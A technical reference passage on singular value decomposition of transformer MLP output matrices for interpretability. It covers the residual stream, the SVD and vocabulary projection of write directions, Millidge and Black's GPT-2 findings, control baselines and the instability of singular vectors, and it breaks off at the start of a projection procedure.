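# Low-rank decomposition of MLP output weights in transformers

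## What an MLP layer writes, and the matrix tools needed to study it

Low-rank decomposition of MLP output weights is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position on its own. Every MLP layer ends by multiplying a long vector by the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and adding the result to a running total that all later layers use. Researchers rewrite this matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which can only add a multiple of one fixed direction, and check whether a few pieces account for the layer's part in some behaviour. "Low-rank writer" is an informal description of those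 few pieces.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers. Each layer then computes another vector of $d$ numbers for each token and adds it to that token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a matrix product to it.

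Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes its negative. For the same reason, multiplying a later layer's input matrix by an earlier layer's output matrix gives the direct connection between the two, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They also point out that the stream has no privileged basis, because rotating every matrix that touches it in the same way leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Single coordinates of the stream therefore need not mean anything, and an analyst has to look for meaningful directions instead.

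An MLP layer typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many units have written to the stream as it has dimensions, so they cannot all write in perpendicular directions.

### The equations of an MLP layer

With vectors as columns, a standard MLP layer takes an input $x$ (the residual stream at one position, usually after a rescaling step described below) and computes

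$$h = f(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The function $f$ acts on each entry separately. In older models it is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. The $m$ entries of $h$ are the hidden activations, one for each hidden unit or "neuron". The layer adds the vector $y$ to the stream. $W_{\text{out}}$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that much of this literature uses, $d$ is 768 and $m$ is 3,072.

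Many newer models use a gated layer instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of the MLP with a product of two projections. The SwiGLU version, without biases, is

$$h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\text{Swish}(z)$ is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. A gated layer has three matrices rather than two, so Shazeer cut the hidden size from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. In a T5-style model the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

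Names vary between papers. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) follows the common usage, in which the gate projection passes through the nonlinearity, the up projection does not, and the down projection is $W_{\text{out}}$. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) swaps "gate" and "up". Nobody disputes which matrix comes last, and the last step has the same form in both designs. Leaving the bias aside,

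$$W_{\text{out}}\,h = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_m w_m,$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Each neuron owns one fixed vector, and its hidden activation sets how much of that vector the layer adds.

A toy layer with $d = m = 2$ will serve for the rest of this section:

$$W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 5 \\ 2 & 11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its first neuron writes $(10, 2)$ per unit of activation and its second writes $(5, 11)$. If $h = (3, 4)$, the layer writes $(50, 50)$.

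### Reading the columns one neuron at a time

The obvious way to study $W_{\text{out}}$ is to interpret each column separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues treated each neuron as a memory cell. The neuron's input weights are a "key" that matches some pattern in the text, and its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the "value" that the layer adds when the pattern occurs. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with $d = 1{,}024$ and $m = 4{,}096$. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 text prefixes that activated it most, and human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key.

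The values were harder to interpret than the keys. Multiplying a value by the model's output embedding ranks the possible next tokens. The researchers compared the top token with the word that followed in the key's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to about 3.5 percent, compared with the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to look for concepts among the 30 top-ranked tokens of sampled values. In GPT-2 small, 37 percent of the tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors with matching statistics. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1 and 22.7 percent. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar,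 Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the same vocabulary reading to the keys and the attention matrices, mostly in GPT-2 medium.

Single columns carry some meaning, but they are a poor summary of what a layer does on a given input. In the 2020 experiments, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so the layer's output combined hundreds of columns. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top predicted token differed from the top token of every individual column. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) distinguish a per-neuron view, which treats columns individually, from a per-layer view, in which the whole vector $h$ is the key and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps it to a value. Low-rank decomposition belongs with the per-layer view because its basic units are combinations of neurons.

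### Singular value decomposition

The standard tool for finding such combinations is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms:

$$W_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{out}}\,h = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot h)\,u_i .$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. The vectors $u_i$ have $d$ entries and are directions in the residual stream, called write directions. The vectors $v_i$ have $m$ entries and are directions in the space of hidden activations, called trigger directions. The $u_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_i$. The second formula takes the dot product of $h$ with each trigger direction $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, scales the write direction $u_i$ by the result, and sums over all $i$.

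For the toy matrix, the first write direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the first trigger direction is $(3, 4)/5$, with $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{200}$, about 14.1. The second pair is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(4, -3)/5$, with $\sigma_2 = \sqrt{50}$, about 7.1. Neither write direction is parallel to a column, and each trigger direction involves both neurons. The blog post *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares singular directions to neurons because both pair an input direction with an output direction. But a neuron applies a nonlinearity between the two, and when $m$ exceeds $d$ the neurons' columns cannot all be orthogonal.

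A few more definitions follow from the same sum.

- **Algebraic rank** is the number $r$ of nonzero singular values, or equally the number of independent directions in which the matrix can write. The toy matrix has rank 2. If its second column were $(20, 4)$, twice the first, it would have rank 1.
- **Truncation to rank $k$** keeps the $k$ largest terms and drops the others. By the Eckart–Young theorem no other matrix of rank at most $k$ comes closer to the original, whether one measures the error by the sum of squared entries or by the largest singular value of the difference. For the toy matrix, truncation to rank 1 gives two identical rows, $(6, 8)$ and $(6, 8)$.
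- **Energy** is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. The toy matrix has energy $100 + 25 + 4 + 121 = 250$, and the first term holds 200 of it, or 80 percent.
- **A projector** $P = QQ^{\top}$, where the $k$ columns of $Q$ are orthogonal unit vectors, keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace they span and removes the rest. With $Q = (1, 0)^{\top}$ it turns the write $(50, 50)$ into $(50, 0)$. A projected matrix $PW_{\text{out}}$ can never have rank above $k$, whatever the weights are.
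- **The unembedding** $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of the row for "dog" with the final residual stream is the score, or logit, that the model gives to "dog" as the next token.

Energy depends only on the weights, not on which hidden activations occur in practice. The SVD treats all directions of $h$ equally, including those that no input produces. For example, the toy matrix's second trigger direction is proportional to $(4, -3)$, but a ReLU layer could not produce hidden activations in that direction because ReLU outputs are never negative. $h$ has a privileged basis because $f$ acts on each neuron separately, but the trigger directions need not align with it.

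**Rows and columns.** This reference writes vectors as columns, as do the papers by Elhage and colleagues and Benz and colleagues. Shazeer, Dar and colleagues, and many programmers write vectors as rows, so the layer computes $hW$ and the matrix is the transpose of the one here. Transposing swaps the left and right singular vectors, so the write directions are left singular vectors in the column convention and right singular vectors in the row convention. A reader who confuses the two will mistake vectors of length 3,072 for residual-stream directions, or the reverse. Some papers mix the conventions. The 2022 paper on vocabulary concepts gives its value matrix $m$ rows and $d$ columns but calls the values its columns, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) indexes them the same way. In either convention, the write directions are the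 singular vectors of length $d$, so a reader can identify them by checking the matrix's dimensions.

### Layer normalisation

Between the stream and each layer's input matrix most models insert a normalisation step, which keeps the size of the numbers under control. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two usual forms side by side. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the $d$ entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm, which the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use, is simpler:

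$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Most of LayerNorm is harmless for a linear analysis. Subtracting the mean is a projection, written $I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025). The gains and shifts are fixed, so an analyst can fold them into the next matrix. Only the division by the vector's size depends on the input, and it scales the whole vector at each position by a single number. Dar and colleagues ignore LayerNorm, arguing that it changes magnitudes but not directions. This is strictly true only after the gains and mean subtraction have been folded into the neighbouring weights, because unequal gains change a vector's direction.

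The position of the normalisation step matters more. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, compare the usual placement, where the model normalises only the MLP's input, with a newer one that also normalises its output before adding it to the stream:

$$x + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x)) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad x + \text{Norm}(\text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x))).$$

Google's Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each MLP layer. Kim and colleagues put OLMo 2, an open model, in the same class, but the equations in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) normalise only the output.

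In these models $W_{\text{out}}\,h$ is not yet what enters the stream. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) works out the Gemma 2 case for the attention block, where the output norm amounts to a fixed gain of $1 + \gamma$ on each coordinate and one scalar per token. The same algebra gives the MLP's write as

$$\frac{1}{\text{RMS}(W_{\text{out}}\,h)}\;\text{diag}(1 + \gamma)\,W_{\text{out}}\,h .$$

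The matrix to decompose is then $\text{diag}(1+\gamma)\,W_{\text{out}}$, whose singular directions generally differ from those of $W_{\text{out}}$ alone. Because of the scalar, doubling all the hidden activations leaves the write unchanged, so $v_i \cdot h$ determines a direction's share of the write rather than its absolute size.

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a set of model parts, and the connections among them, that together produce a specified behaviour. Finding a direction in a weight matrix does not show that the direction belongs to a circuit, so researchers intervene on a running model to test this.

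Ablation removes the contribution of one part of the model, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Benz and colleagues' tool can switch off a single column of $W_{\text{out}}$ by setting its hidden activation to zero. Activation patching records an activation while the model processes one prompt, inserts it into a run on another prompt, and measures how far the output moves towards the first prompt's output.

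These tests can also be unstable. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to find the layer and token most responsible for recalling a fact. When Benz and colleagues applied it to GPT2-XL with three phrasings of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and Paris, it identified layers 16, 12 and 20. This case study used only a handful of prompts, but it is a reason to repeat an intervention across wordings before trusting the location it identifies.

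### Why the output matrix, and how it differs from an attention head

Researchers analyse $W_{\text{out}}$ this way because it is the linear half of the MLP. Once $h$ is known, the layer's write is a matrix product, added to the residual stream that every later layer shares. For the last MLP layer, the product $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ gives each neuron's effect on the logits directly, up to the final normalisation. No single matrix describes how the layer computes $h$ from the stream, because that computation passes through $f$, or through $f$ and a gate. An SVD of $W_{\text{out}}$ can therefore show what the layer is able to add and which pattern of hidden activations adds it, but not which texts produce that pattern.

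Attention heads are an imperfect analogy for MLP layers because their low rank is built into the architecture. A head takes a weighted average of the streams at earlier positions and multiplies it by the output-value matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. This $d$ by $d$ matrix is the product of a $d$ by $d_{\text{head}}$ matrix and a $d_{\text{head}}$ by $d$ matrix, which Dar and colleagues write out as a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ rank-one terms, so its rank cannot exceed $d_{\text{head}}$. In GPT-2 small that dimension is 64, so at least 704 of the 768 singular values of every head's $W_{OV}$ are exactly zero, both before and after training.

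The architecture forces an attention head to be low-rank, but $W_{\text{out}}$ has no such bottleneck. In GPT-2 small it is 768 by 3,072 and can have any rank up to 768, and a matrix of that shape with random entries has rank 768 almost surely. A full-rank matrix can still be approximately low-rank, meaning that a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* shows a 1,024 by 768 transformer weight matrix of rank 768 whose singular values are mostly small. Whether an MLP output matrix is approximately low-rank is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how small a singular value must be to be treated as negligible.

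## Singular value decomposition of the whole output matrix

The most direct way to use the SVD on an MLP layer is to decompose all of $W_{\text{out}}$ at once and translate each write direction into vocabulary. Beren Millidge and Sid Black at Conjecture started this practice in their 2022 post *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*. Their method needs only the weights, whereas earlier researchers had mostly applied the SVD to a network's activations or to correlations between its inputs and outputs, which require data. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, develops the idea into a general method for MLP layers.

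### From a write direction to a list of tokens

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take the output matrix of one layer and compute its SVD.
2. Pick a write direction $u_i$, usually starting from the largest singular value.
3. Multiply it by the unembedding. The product $W_U u_i$ has one score per vocabulary token.
4. Sort the scores and read the tokens at the top and bottom of the ranking.

Ignoring the final normalisation, each score is how much a unit step along $u_i$ would raise that token's logit if the outputs of later layers stayed the same.

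The toy matrix from the previous section has write directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the rows of $W_U$ are $(1,1)$ for "the", $(1,-1)$ for "fire" and $(-1,1)$ for "ice". Multiplying $W_U$ by the first direction gives a score of 1.41 for "the" and zero for the other two tokens. Multiplying it by the second gives 1.41 for "fire", zero for "the" and −1.41 for "ice". An analyst would call the first a common-word direction and the second a fire-versus-ice direction.

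Lists from real models can look nearly as clean. Millidge and Black's clearest examples come from attention heads in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model. In head 10 of layer 22, the second direction promotes words about writing, the third and fourth promote words about recording, and the seventh promotes words about social media.

A short token list is a lossy summary of a direction. Millidge and Black also built a search tool that turns a set of query words into a vector and finds the singular directions closest to it. When they used a direction's own top tokens as the query, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with that direction, so it captured about a quarter of the direction's squared length. They did not know why the similarity was so low, but converting words back to vectors may explain some of the loss.

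### Why each direction has two ends

The SVD does not fix the sign of a pair of singular vectors. Flipping the sign of both vectors leaves the term unchanged, because $\sigma\,(-u)(-v)^{\top} = \sigma\,u v^{\top}$. The software's choice of sign therefore determines which tokens appear at the top of a list and which at the bottom.

Having two ends is not arbitrary, however, because the layer adds $\sigma_i (v_i \cdot h)\,u_i$ to the stream, and $v_i \cdot h$ can be positive on one input and negative on another. In the toy layer, activating only the first neuron, $h = (1,0)$, adds $(4,-4)$ along the second write direction, which promotes "fire". Activating only the second neuron, $h = (0,1)$, adds $(-3,3)$, which promotes "ice". The first trigger direction has two positive entries and ReLU activations are never negative, so a ReLU layer can push towards "the" but never away from it. Whether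 a real layer uses both ends of a direction depends on the values of $v_i \cdot h$ on real text, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

Millidge and Black found that the two ends of a direction usually concern related topics but are occasionally opposites. In head 3 of layer 22 in GPT-2 medium, one direction has words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. They suggested that opposites can share a direction with little loss because a text rarely involves both at once.

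### Millidge and Black's results on GPT-2

Their main claim is that about 70 to 80 percent of the top 50 singular vectors are highly interpretable in the network's later blocks. Their published counts cover fewer than 50 directions and come from two labelling exercises, one by hand and one by GPT-3.

Millidge and Black hand-labelled the first 40 directions of each of the 24 input matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ in GPT-2 medium, 960 directions in all, which took about six hours. They did not label the directions of $W_{\text{out}}$. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its listed tokens fitted one theme, and rejected directions that clearly mixed several themes, along with most of the doubtful cases. The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with depth. It also varied with the singular index $i$. The first direction was generally uninterpretable, the middle ones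 were the clearest, and later ones became less clear again.

To cover more matrices, they asked GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of every MLP layer in GPT-2 small, medium and large. In the first prompt, they gave GPT-3 a direction's token list and asked for a shared theme, allowing "no shared semantic meaning" as an answer. In a second prompt, the verifier, they gave it the list and the proposed theme and asked whether the theme was right. They counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both. The share of interpretable directions typically rose from 40 to 50 percent in early layers to 80 to 90 percent in late ones.

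This second exercise is the post's only quantitative evidence about $W_{\text{out}}$. It showed no clear difference between input and output matrices across the three models. In GPT-2 medium, though, the output matrices looked weaker: their interpretability peaked in the middle layers and then fell, while that of the input matrices kept rising. When Millidge and Black read the lists, they also saw fewer very clear directions in that model's $W_{\text{out}}$ than in its $W_{\text{in}}$. The other models had a milder late decline, which Millidge and Black could not explain.

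### The first direction and token frequency

The first singular direction almost always differed from the rest, with the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary at one end and the rarest at the other. One would expect this if many columns of the matrix share a common component, since the SVD tends to collect such a component in its first term.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) give a more specific account for the last layer of a larger model, Pythia-12B. They found that 36 of the 5,120 coordinates of that layer's output are extreme on most inputs. When they set all the other coordinates to zero, the model predicted only 195 distinct tokens over 50,000 texts, and it predicted "the" more than 15,000 times. Setting those 36 to zero instead lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent. The 36 coordinates constantly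 push predictions towards common words, and the other coordinates outweigh them when the context calls for a rarer word.

Macocco and colleagues then took the SVD of the last MLP's output matrix. In the first write direction, 7 entries lay more than three standard deviations from the mean, and 4 of these were among the 36 coordinates that favour frequent tokens. In the second direction, 25 of 43 such entries were. Chance would give fewer than one in either case. The layer's leading write directions therefore write strongly to coordinates that favour frequent tokens, although this overlap is not a causal test. Most of the eight models studied showed similar overlaps. In OPT-13B, Gemma-2-9B and StableLM-12B, however, the extreme coordinates did not clearly promote frequent words.

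The pattern may extend beyond language models. Brown, a researcher who had decomposed the weights of image classifiers, commented on the post that the top singular direction is systematically less interpretable in those models too. In the vision network VGG-16, it tended to respond to fur or hair texture, which many image classes share.

### Deleting singular vectors

Near the end of the post, Millidge and Black edited the weights directly. To delete a direction, they subtracted its rank-one term from the matrix:

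$$W' = W - \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Removing one term from the SVD leaves the others unchanged, because they are already orthogonal to it. Millidge and Black recomputed the SVD of an edited matrix and found all the other directions still present. Some had changed sign, so they had to print both ends of each direction to confirm that none was missing.

One test used the output-value matrix of head 3 in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium and a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting the direction associated with fire lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions did. Deleting a direction associated with ice raised it.

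This tested only one concept in one attention head, and the post describes no comparable edit to an MLP output matrix. Millidge and Black acknowledged that a single deletion rarely changes the model's final output, probably because many layers do similar processing. A reader proposed deleting every uninterpretable direction in the network, or every interpretable one, and comparing the damage, but Millidge and Black had not tried this. Later researchers developed more systematic tests that used learned masks and contribution scores instead of single deletions.

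### How reliable the labels are

Millidge and Black acknowledged that there is no ground truth for whether a token list is "interpretable", and they sometimes preferred GPT-3's judgement to their own. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, which the verifier only partly corrected. GPT-3's answers also changed with the number and choice of worked examples in the prompt.

The share of directions labelled interpretable by hand rises and then falls with singular index, whereas the share labelled interpretable by GPT-3 stays at about 70 to 80 percent from the first direction to the thirtieth. Millidge and Black called this "a major inconsistency". A worked example in the GPT-3 prompts may partly explain it. The example lists very frequent tokens, including "the", "and", "a" and several punctuation marks, and the example answer calls them prepositions. The prompt therefore showed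 GPT-3 a frequency direction labelled as meaningful, while the human labellers treated the frequency direction as uninterpretable. This could explain the difference for the first direction, but not why the hand labels also decline at higher indices.

Another worked example shows how much the label depends on the labeller's threshold. The verifier prompt includes a list of fifteen tokens, among them "balloon", "Wind", "Wings", "flying" and "FAA" (the US aviation regulator), and gives "no shared semantic meaning" as the right answer. On a generous count, ten of the fifteen tokens (67 percent) concern air or flight, just under the threshold used in the hand labelling.

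Millidge and Black also argue that singular directions are better units of analysis than neurons, most of which looked to them like mixtures of topics. They do not report how many neurons were interpretable under the same labelling procedure, so their post does not show how large the advantage is, or whether one exists for $W_{\text{out}}$.

### Whether a Gaussian matrix is a strong enough control

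Millidge and Black applied the same procedure to random Gaussian matrices as a check against chance and found no semantic structure. This rules out the possibility that any token list seems meaningful to a reader looking for patterns, but it provides little evidence about the SVD.

The singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix, unlike those of trained weights, point in uniformly random directions, so they have almost no correlation with any row of the unembedding $W_U$. Any vector that correlates with a group of similar rows in $W_U$ gives a coherent list of top-ranked tokens, wherever the vector comes from. For instance, the sum of the rows for "dog" and "puppy" would very likely rank pet words highly.

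The unembedding can produce such lists without any MLP weights. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, took the SVD of the unembedding alone in three models. One direction in Gemma-2-2B listed French plural adjectives, and another listed adverbs such as "ironically" and "inevitably". In GPT-OSS-120B, one direction listed software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". The paper is a single-author company preprint, and its interpretations of the lists are subjective, as all such interpretations are. It still shows that a write direction of $W_{\text{out}}$ could produce a clean list merely because it aligns with one of the unembedding's leading directions.

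One reader of the 2022 post noted that latent semantic analysis, an old information retrieval technique, also yields interpretable dimensions by applying the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. A coherent topic list may therefore reflect word co-occurrence rather than anything specific to how the network computes.

Random vectors that share some statistics with the trained weights look more meaningful than Gaussian noise. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used such vectors as a baseline in 2022, and annotators still found concepts in them, though less than half as often as in real columns of $W_{\text{out}}$. A stricter control for the SVD would use combinations of a layer's own columns, $W_{\text{out}}\,g$ with $g$ drawn at random. These vectors keep any overall alignment the layer has with the vocabulary but are chosen without the SVD. If their token lists were as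 coherent as those of the singular directions, the SVD would have added nothing. Millidge and Black did not report this comparison.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, provide evidence that trained columns do have such an alignment. They measured the kurtosis of each column's token scores $z = W_U w$:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{s}\right)^{4}\right] - 3,$$

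where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the vocabulary. The value is zero for a Gaussian distribution and large when a few tokens have extreme scores. In OLMo-2-7B, the median kurtosis of the $W_{\text{out}}$ columns was near zero at initialisation. It rose sharply early in training and ended up highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. The link between $W_{\text{out}}$ and the vocabulary is therefore learned, but individual neurons have it too. A comparison between singular directions and Gaussian noise cannot separate what the SVD contributes from what training gave to the matrix as a whole.

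Scores like this could also replace some of the subjective labelling. Avrahamy and colleagues tested kurtosis on neurons that earlier researchers had identified as encoding a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B. However, no such score measures meaning directly. Kurtosis is also high for directions dominated by under-trained "glitch tokens" with abnormally large vectors, and Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude these from their search. Miyashita's coherence score is the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of a direction's top 20 tokens. It is very high for directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B that list Korean characters with nothing in common except their script.

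### Token lists in early and late layers

Multiplying a write direction by $W_U$ gives only its direct effect on the output. The last layer has no other effect, but a vector that an early layer writes also passes through the attention heads and MLPs of every later layer, which can transform it before the unembedding.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested how well token lists predict the effect of a direction at each depth of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. They added a multiple of a write direction to the stream where the MLP's normalised output enters it, and recorded how the next-token logits changed, averaged over up to eight texts. They computed the rank correlation between these changes and the scores from the unembedding. A correlation of 1 would mean that the token list orders the whole vocabulary correctly.

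| Layers of Gemma-2-2B | Rank correlation for MLP write directions |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 |
| 25 | about 0.91 |

In the first six layers, the token list is almost useless for predicting what the direction does to the output, and it is still a poor predictor in the middle of the model. The preprint covers only one model, and its write directions came from separate SVDs of blocks of columns rather than one SVD of the whole matrix. But the experiment tests how well tokens describe a direction's effect, and the method for translating a direction into tokens is the same whichever decomposition produced it.

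Millidge and Black's impressions of GPT-2 medium agree with this. In the earliest layers, up to about layer 5, most directions had no clear theme. More directions there than in later layers seemed to concern syntax or tokenisation, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", numbers, or word fragments. A direction may still have a function even if its token list is unreadable. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that some known components, including ones that regulate the model's confidence or process word position, work in directions that the vocabulary projection misses.

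### Large singular values and actual writes

The SVD is computed without real inputs, so a large singular value does not show that the layer often writes in the corresponding direction. Manvi and Tajreen measured the share of each write's squared length along a given direction, averaged it over about 16,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and subtracted the share for a random direction. For the top directions of the whole output matrix, the resulting score averaged between 0.012 and 0.016 in five reported layers. For directions from separate SVDs of column blocks, it averaged between 0.107 and 0.172 in four of those layers and 0.013 in the last.

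The paper concludes that a single SVD summarises the layer's writes badly, but the averages exaggerate the difference. The shares of a write's squared length along orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so the average over $n$ of them is at most $1/n$. The default settings give 18 blocks with two directions each, or 36 directions, which caps the average for the whole-matrix SVD at 0.028. Directions from different blocks need not be orthogonal, so several of them can count the same part of the write. If the comparison did use 36 directions, an average of 0.012 to 0.016 means that the whole-matrix directions together held roughly half of the write's squared length.

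### Instability when singular values are close

Even a perfect token list is of little use if the SVD could equally well have returned a different direction. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the 2022 post. When two singular values are equal, rotating the two write directions within their plane and applying the same rotation to the trigger directions gives another valid SVD, so only the plane is well defined. When the values are close but not equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate the directions substantially.

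Two matrices show the effect:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 0 \\ 0 & 99 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 1 \\ 1 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices $A = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 0 \\ 0 & 99 \end{pmatrix}$ and $B = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 1 \\ 1 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$ differ by at most 1 in each entry, and both have singular values 101 and 99. But the write directions of $B$, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, are 45 degrees from those of $A$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the first coordinate promotes words about fire and the second promotes words about dogs, the token lists for $A$ would show two clean topics. The first list for $B$ would mix them, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the model links fire with dogs. The same change has less effect when the singular values are further apart. Adding $B - A$ to a diagonal matrix with entries 200 and 100 rotates its write directions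 by only about 0.6 degrees.

Wedin's theorem (1972) limits how far a perturbation of the matrix can rotate the subspace spanned by one or more singular directions. The sine of the largest angle between the old and new subspaces is at most the size of the perturbation (its largest singular value) divided by the gap between the group's singular values and all the others, with one set of values taken from the old matrix and the other from the new. In the example, the perturbation has size $\sqrt{2}$ and the gap is 2, so the bound is $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.707$, the sine of 45 degrees. Because the gap ignores differences within the group, directions with close singular values can together span a stable subspace even when none of them is stable individually.

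In practice the perturbation may be a rounding error, further training, or a harmless rewriting of the weights, such as subtracting the mean from each column. TransformerLens includes a tool, *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, that automates the method for $W_{\text{in}}$, $W_{\text{out}}$ and attention heads. Its developers warn in the documentation that numerical instability makes results inconsistent across devices, and that the library's default settings do not reproduce the 2022 post very well. Some of the inconsistency could be changes of sign, which swap the top and bottom of a list.

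Millidge and Black replied that close singular values were probably not a problem for the attention heads they had shown. Their original plot was misleading because it included the values after the 64th, which are zero by construction, making the first 64 look almost identical. In a new plot of only those 64, the values declined roughly exponentially, and no two neighbouring values seemed close enough to be a problem.

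The reply does not settle the question for MLP matrices. In GPT-2 medium, $W_{\text{out}}$ has up to 1,024 nonzero singular values, compared with 64 for an attention head. Millidge and Black also described the MLP spectra as following a power law. Under exponential decline, each value is smaller than the one before by a constant percentage, whereas under a power law that percentage shrinks along the spectrum. For example, if the values fell as $1/\sqrt{i}$, the second would be 29 percent below the first, the tenth about 5 percent below the ninth, and the fiftieth about 1 percent below the forty-ninth.

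The extreme case is a matrix that training has barely changed. A random 1,024 by 4,096 matrix with independent entries of variance 1 has all its singular values between about 32 and 96, so neighbouring values are on average only 0.06 apart. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes their distribution. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares this law with the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, and finds that some types of matrix depart from it substantially while others stay close to their initial state. Where part of a spectrum still follows the law, the order and identity of individual directions mean very little.

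A list can mix topics because of instability, or because the model stores more features than $d$ orthogonal directions can represent. To test for instability, the analyst can compare the gap around $\sigma_i$ with the size of a plausible perturbation, or add a little noise to $W_{\text{out}}$ and repeat the SVD. If $u_i$ changes but the subspace it shares with its neighbours does not, the analyst should interpret the subspace rather than $u_i$ alone.

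## Projecting the output matrix onto a chosen subspace

The SVD of a whole output matrix ranks write directions by strength, but the strongest ones may be unrelated to the behaviour an analyst wants to explain. In GPT-2, for example, the first direction mostly separates common tokens from rare ones. An analyst who already knows which subspace of the residual stream matters can project the output matrix onto it and decompose the result.

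### The procedure

The method is ordinary linear algebra.

1. Choose the directions of interest in the residual stream and orthonormalise them, for instance with a QR factorisation. They form a matrix $Q$ with $d$ rows and $k$ orthonormal columns.
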